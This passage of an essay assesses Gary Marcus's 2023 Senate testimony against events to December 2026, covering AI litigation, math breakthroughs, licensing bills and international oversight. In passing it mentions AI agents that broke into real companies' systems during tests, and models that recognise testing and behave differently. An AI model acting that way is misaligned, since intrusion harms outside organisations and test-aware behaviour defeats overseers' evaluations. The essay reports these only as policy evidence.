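The suits over deaths moved much faster than that. A federal judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims seven months after she filed, and she and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, about fifteen months after she filed. OpenAI announced parental controls within a week or so of the Raine suit. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack four months earlier. Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December.

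Marcus was right that litigation can take a decade, but the inference he drew from that has held up badly. Events have supported Hawley's answer that "the threat of litigation is a powerful tool." Marcus was still partly right, because a settlement leaves no ruling on who is liable, so the next family has to argue the question again, and a suit over a death comes too late to help the person who died.

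### The pace of AI

At the hearing, Marcus said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was "not that close", and suggested "maybe let's say it's 50 years". He expected people to laugh in 20 years at how unreliable the AI of 2023 was and how poorly it planned and reasoned. He said there was already a modest amount of self-improvement and that a lot more "could happen in 2 years, it could happen in 20 years".

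That timetable has held up worst in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list the results of 2026. In May an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI produced a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it produced solutions to hundreds of other open questions. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a proof of 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community has confirmed that the proof is correct.

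De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people understanding, which a proof nobody can follow doesn't do. This is a serious argument about the purpose of mathematics, but it has little bearing on Marcus's forecast, which was about what machines would be able to do.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gives reasons to think AGI has not arrived. Alpöge guided the work for months. The system also relied on Lean and on a library of formal mathematics that many people had spent years building, and few other fields have comparable resources. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and changed little outside chess. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also reports that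 human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest part of this. IBM built Deep Blue to play chess, while Claude also writes software, answers medical questions and, as Anthropic found, breaks into computers. The point about checking is much stronger, and it draws the most useful disagreement from his critics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI and thinks the methods should carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including the work of making AI better. If he is right, needing checkable problems doesn't limit the methods much.

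OpenAI's figures partly support both sides. It reported in November 2026 that its agents, working unaided, completed an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building later models was a major factor in recent gains.

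About three and a half years after Marcus gave a range of 2 to 20 years, AI does much more to improve AI than it did in 2023. His remark is partly borne out, but it remains unclear how much this work has sped up progress. The range was also so wide that it was very unlikely to be wrong.

AGI is harder to score because the two sides are measuring different things. In early 2026 four academics argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence, partly because of its performance on the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that the term has always meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They argue that similar behavior can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs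 of people, including ones they have never seen, but nobody concludes that they reason as people do. On this view, reliability in messy, unfamiliar situations has to be shown separately from a high test score.

Part of their case already looks dated. They played down AI's solutions to some of Erdős's open problems because some problems stay open only because they are obscure, not because they are deep. That argument doesn't apply to the Riemann Hypothesis. Their demand for reliability has held up better, and the agents that attacked real companies while supposedly taking a test are good evidence for it.

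Marcus has also changed his view a little. Around October 2025 he wrote that anyone expecting the current paradigm to be close to AGI was "delusional". A year later, in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he conceded that OpenAI's new system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or could be a clever trick with no generality. He complained, reasonably, that the company had disclosed too little about its method and failure rate for anyone to tell.

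Marcus's claim that AGI was not close cannot be scored, and his guess of 50 years points to 2073. But the evidence since his testimony makes so long a wait look less likely. He expected that in 20 years people would laugh at the planning and reasoning of 2023's AI, which already look primitive after three and a half. His June remark that AI able to reason about human values was "a long way away" can't be scored either, because it gave no date or test.

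On jobs, Marcus asked whether the change would take 10 years or 100, and said that nobody knew. That range is too wide to score. His firmer claim, that AGI "will replace a large fraction of human jobs", can't be tested until AGI arrives, so his disagreement with Altman about whether new work will replace the old remains open.

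## The proposals for an FDA-like agency and an international body

### What Marcus asked for

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Marcus first proposed a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new medicines. He also wanted a "nimble monitoring agency" with authority to recall products. His third proposal was public funding for research on trustworthy AI, because he thought current technology was poor at behaving ethically and honestly.

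Marcus gave more details of his proposal in June 2023. A company planning a large release would submit a safety case, a documented argument that the benefits outweigh the harms. Outside experts would review it, as in scientific peer review, and could demand more data or further safeguards. Small research releases would need little more than registration. Audits would continue after release. At the hearing, he had put a large release at "let's say, 100 million people". He was comfortable with releases to a million or 10 million people, which might reveal problems before they spread.

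Altman also wanted an agency, but with a different threshold. It would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He said a threshold based on computing power would be the easiest to set, but he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as help someone create a new biological agent. Montgomery wanted the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, such as elections. She told Senator Lindsey Graham that she didn't think the US needed a new agency, then told Booker that she could imagine a need for one.

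Marcus told Senator Hirono that an outside agency should have to approve the cybersecurity of a product like Auto-GPT before its release. But Auto-GPT had far fewer than 100 million users, so under his own threshold it would probably have needed only to register. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests, before any wide release. Altman's proposal fits these events better because it covered the development of models as well as their release.

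### From licensing to repeal

Four months after the hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework close to what Marcus had described, but Congress never enacted it. An independent body would have licensed companies that make advanced general-purpose models, on condition that they test the models before release and report incidents afterwards. People harmed by AI would also have been able to sue, as Hawley had wanted.

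President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was much narrower. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. They didn't need permission to release a model, and the order gave the government no power to recall one. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Altman changed his position too. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025). Goldman found references to AI safety notably absent, though Altman had raised the subject dozens of times in 2023.

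*A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes two versions of Altman's best-known remark from that day. In one, Altman said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. In the other, by the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, he was talking about government approval. Wildeford's version is more plausible, since Altman indicated at the same hearing that OpenAI already used independent safety evaluations.

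By the 2025 hearing, Altman had reversed his position. In 2023, when Graham asked him about an agency that could put a company out of business, he replied that it should clearly have that power. Altman could say in his defence that he had always reserved licensing for systems more powerful than those of 2023. He also told the 2025 hearing that "some policy is good", and that he had become more afraid of it going too far.

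House Republicans went further and tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a version of the ban from its budget bill. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) describes a series of safety bills that followed, with Hawley in a visible role.

### The return of vetting in 2026

The White House moved back towards Marcus's position in 2026, after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company restricted access to it. The administration intervened over Mythos, and officials were reportedly interested in vetting new models the way the FDA vets drugs. In June Trump signed an executive order on the most capable models, known as frontier AI, but an executive order can't create a licensing system that Congress has not authorised. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation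 (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups were still asking the Senate for binding standards and mandatory audits, because the companies' commitments were voluntary.

On 29 September Trump signed a safety accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It carries no penalties, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force overseeing the accord. In October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

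In early December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. By the end of the month each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor its models. Board reviews and standards for controlling the models follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The outside audits resemble the checks Marcus wanted, except that each company hires its own auditor and faces no penalty for missing the deadline.

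*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's approach as, in effect, approval before release. If that is right, companies already wait for permission much as Marcus proposed, but no law sets the test, and a later administration could drop the practice at will.

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills before Congress in December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to Marcus's design, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organisations would do the testing. Whether the rules apply to a model would depend on how advanced it is, as Altman wanted.

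The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before release and also before the companies used them internally, which would fill the gap in Marcus's plan. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

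None of these bills is law, and recent experience is discouraging. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Opinion in Congress has shifted, though. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from that month that would have overridden state AI laws in return for a federal power to block unsafe models. None of December's three bills would override stronger state laws.

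While Congress has debated AI regulation, some states have passed their own laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but they don't need the state's approval to release a model.

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, order companies to restrict or recall them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks, but they don't need a licence. The EU therefore has most of the oversight Marcus wanted after a model's release, but only part of what he wanted beforehand.

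| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Mandatory? | Approval before release? | Power to recall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus's design | Proposal | Yes | Yes, for wide releases | Yes |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Never enacted | Yes | Yes, through a licence | Not spelled out |
| Biden's order | Revoked | Reporting only | No | No |
| White House accord | In effect | No | Not formally | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Pending | Yes, but no binding safety standards | No licence | Can block dangerous models |
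| MONITOR Act | Pending | Yes | Yes | Can block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes | Government testing first | Emergency orders to halt |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes | No | Yes |

Blocking a release is easier than undoing one, and few American proposals deal with recall directly. The closest is a House bill from July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

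Research funding has attracted much less attention. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, while Congress gave the American equivalent up to $10 million in 2024. Neither sum went mainly to the research Marcus had in mind, on AI that could reason about human values.

### Does the FDA analogy hold?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They focused on approval regulation, in which a government licence depends on experiments the developer must run. They concluded that simply copying the drug system would suit frontier AI badly, but that better testing and experience with lighter rules might make approval workable later.

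One of their reasons is that the product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed compound, but other people can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after a regulator has approved it. Auto-GPT, for example, connected GPT-4 to new tools. Responsibility is also spread across the companies that build, adapt and deploy a model. The harms are harder to estimate because a drug trial can show how often a side effect occurs, while nobody can give a sound probability for a kind of accident that has never happened. A drug mostly endangers the person who takes it, whereas an AI agent can harm people who have never used it.

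The shortage of reliable tests is probably the most serious difficulty. Marcus raised part of it himself when he told Blumenthal that researchers can't properly measure a model's accuracy if its training data contained the test material. Unlike drugs, models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

But the history of the FDA gives Marcus some support here. Congress required proof of safety for new drugs in 1938, a decade before the first modern randomised trial of a medicine, and the regulator's demands helped improve testing methods. If lawmakers wait for perfect tests before regulating, nobody may have a strong reason to develop them. Marcus's request for research funding also looks more important now than it did in 2023, because an agency without good tests would have little to base a decision on.

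Delay and the burden on smaller companies are also fair objections. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug about ten months after accepting the application, and the trials before that usually take years, while an AI company may replace its best model within months. Altman warned Senator Peter Welch in 2023 that regulation could slow American companies enough for China to get ahead, and that a burden his company could handle might crush a smaller one.

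A size threshold would exempt most start-ups from Marcus's review, since few would reach 100 million people with a first release. The original FRONTIER Act used financial thresholds instead. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it limited annual independent audits to developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Neither approach removes the delay for the largest companies, which are the ones racing against China.

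Marcus asked for a stronger recall power than the FDA has. The FDA can withdraw its approval of a drug, but it has to rely on manufacturers to recall most drugs voluntarily. A recall of AI would work only for models that run on a company's own computers, because nobody can get back every copy of a model that the public has downloaded.

Hawley thought a new agency would fail for a different reason. Agencies, he said, "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". Marcus shared the worry, telling Welch that Congress might create something that looked like action but only kept out "the little players". Four weeks later, in *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) wrote that he was "really, really worried" about governments making rules that entrenched the big companies. He proposed giving scientists, ethicists and civil society a role in writing the rules.

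There are signs of this in 2026. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the head of the task force may let the industry set up its own body for safety standards. Anthropic also circulated a draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. A company is entitled to propose legislation, and Congress hasn't adopted this draft, so it is evidence of an attempt at influence, not of capture. Still, the more immediate danger seems to be rules too weak to restrain the large companies, rather than rules so heavy that only those companies can comply.

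The risk of regulatory capture is also a poor argument against creating an agency, because companies can influence Congress and voluntary agreements too. Blumenthal raised a more practical concern at the hearing, warning that companies would "run circles around" any number of new agencies if those agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

### The international body

Marcus proposed two international bodies. One, a counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory, would bring together scientists from many countries to work on AI safety. The other would coordinate policy. He argued that companies would support common rules because they would not want to train a separate model for each of 190 countries. When Senator Durbin asked how such a body would get its authority, Marcus said the question was "probably over my pay grade". Altman backed him and pointed to the International Atomic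 Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He thought American influence over the supply of advanced chips might persuade other countries to join.

In November 2023, within six months of Marcus's testimony, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. Later summits produced company pledges and a shared scientific report, but no regulator. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the US and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

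In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI. It has no power to inspect companies or set rules. The panel looks closer to a suggestion from Senator Chris Coons than to anything Marcus proposed. Coons had told Marcus that the UN's climate panel gave countries a common scientific baseline even when they disagreed about policy.

The Paris Call of November 2026 is no more binding. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight, the kind of body Marcus wanted in 2023, to be set up within a year.

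The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it but creates no body to approve or recall models. Only the EU can enforce rules on AI companies across borders, and its authority is limited to products in its own market. The global agency Marcus proposed does not exist. The case for one has grown stronger because AI agents can attack computers in any country, but there is also stronger evidence that the US and China are unwilling to submit to one.

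### Marcus's own review

On the second anniversary of the hearing, Marcus wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025) that "almost none of what was discussed that day has come to fruition". He pointed out that there was no national agency or international governance, and complained that Congress was trying to stop states from acting. He also wrote that "absolutely nothing" was being done about AI-generated misinformation.

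Marcus was right about the agencies but too sweeping about the rest. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that robocalls with AI-generated voices required the recipient's consent, and later fined Steve Kramer $6 million over the fake Biden calls. About twenty states had laws on election deepfakes. Congress had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and Trump signed it three days after Marcus's post. The EU's AI Act had been in force since August 2024, and its ban on certain manipulative systems had applied since February 2025, although its duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun.

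None of this amounted to an FDA for AI, so Marcus's verdict holds for his main proposals, but other parts of it became outdated fairly soon. He described states as "probably our last hope", and California passed its frontier law four months later. He also thought the administration had drowned out voices like Hawley's, but that September Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to require government evaluation of advanced AI before release.

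Marcus's opinion of Altman changed even more. At the hearing, Marcus volunteered that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" to someone sitting beside him. In June 2023 he still thought Altman was "at least in part sincere". By May 2025 he had concluded, "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have."

Altman's later opposition to regulation is weak evidence about his motives at the hearing, because he may have honestly changed his mind. The stronger evidence dates from around the time of the hearing. Marcus notes that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was asking Congress for regulation, though a person can want one law and oppose another. Altman had also told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning an indirect stake through the investment firm Y Combinator or his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund. Senators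 weighing his motives would have wanted to know about these holdings.

Altman has since shifted again. Hashim and colleagues report that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have called for standards to keep people "in control of the future". Altman may be genuinely worried, or he may be "phenomenal at reading the room", as Marcus charged, since much of Washington wanted rules again by then. Marcus gave a better answer in June 2023, when he wrote that Altman's sincerity didn't matter because governments would have to make the rules.
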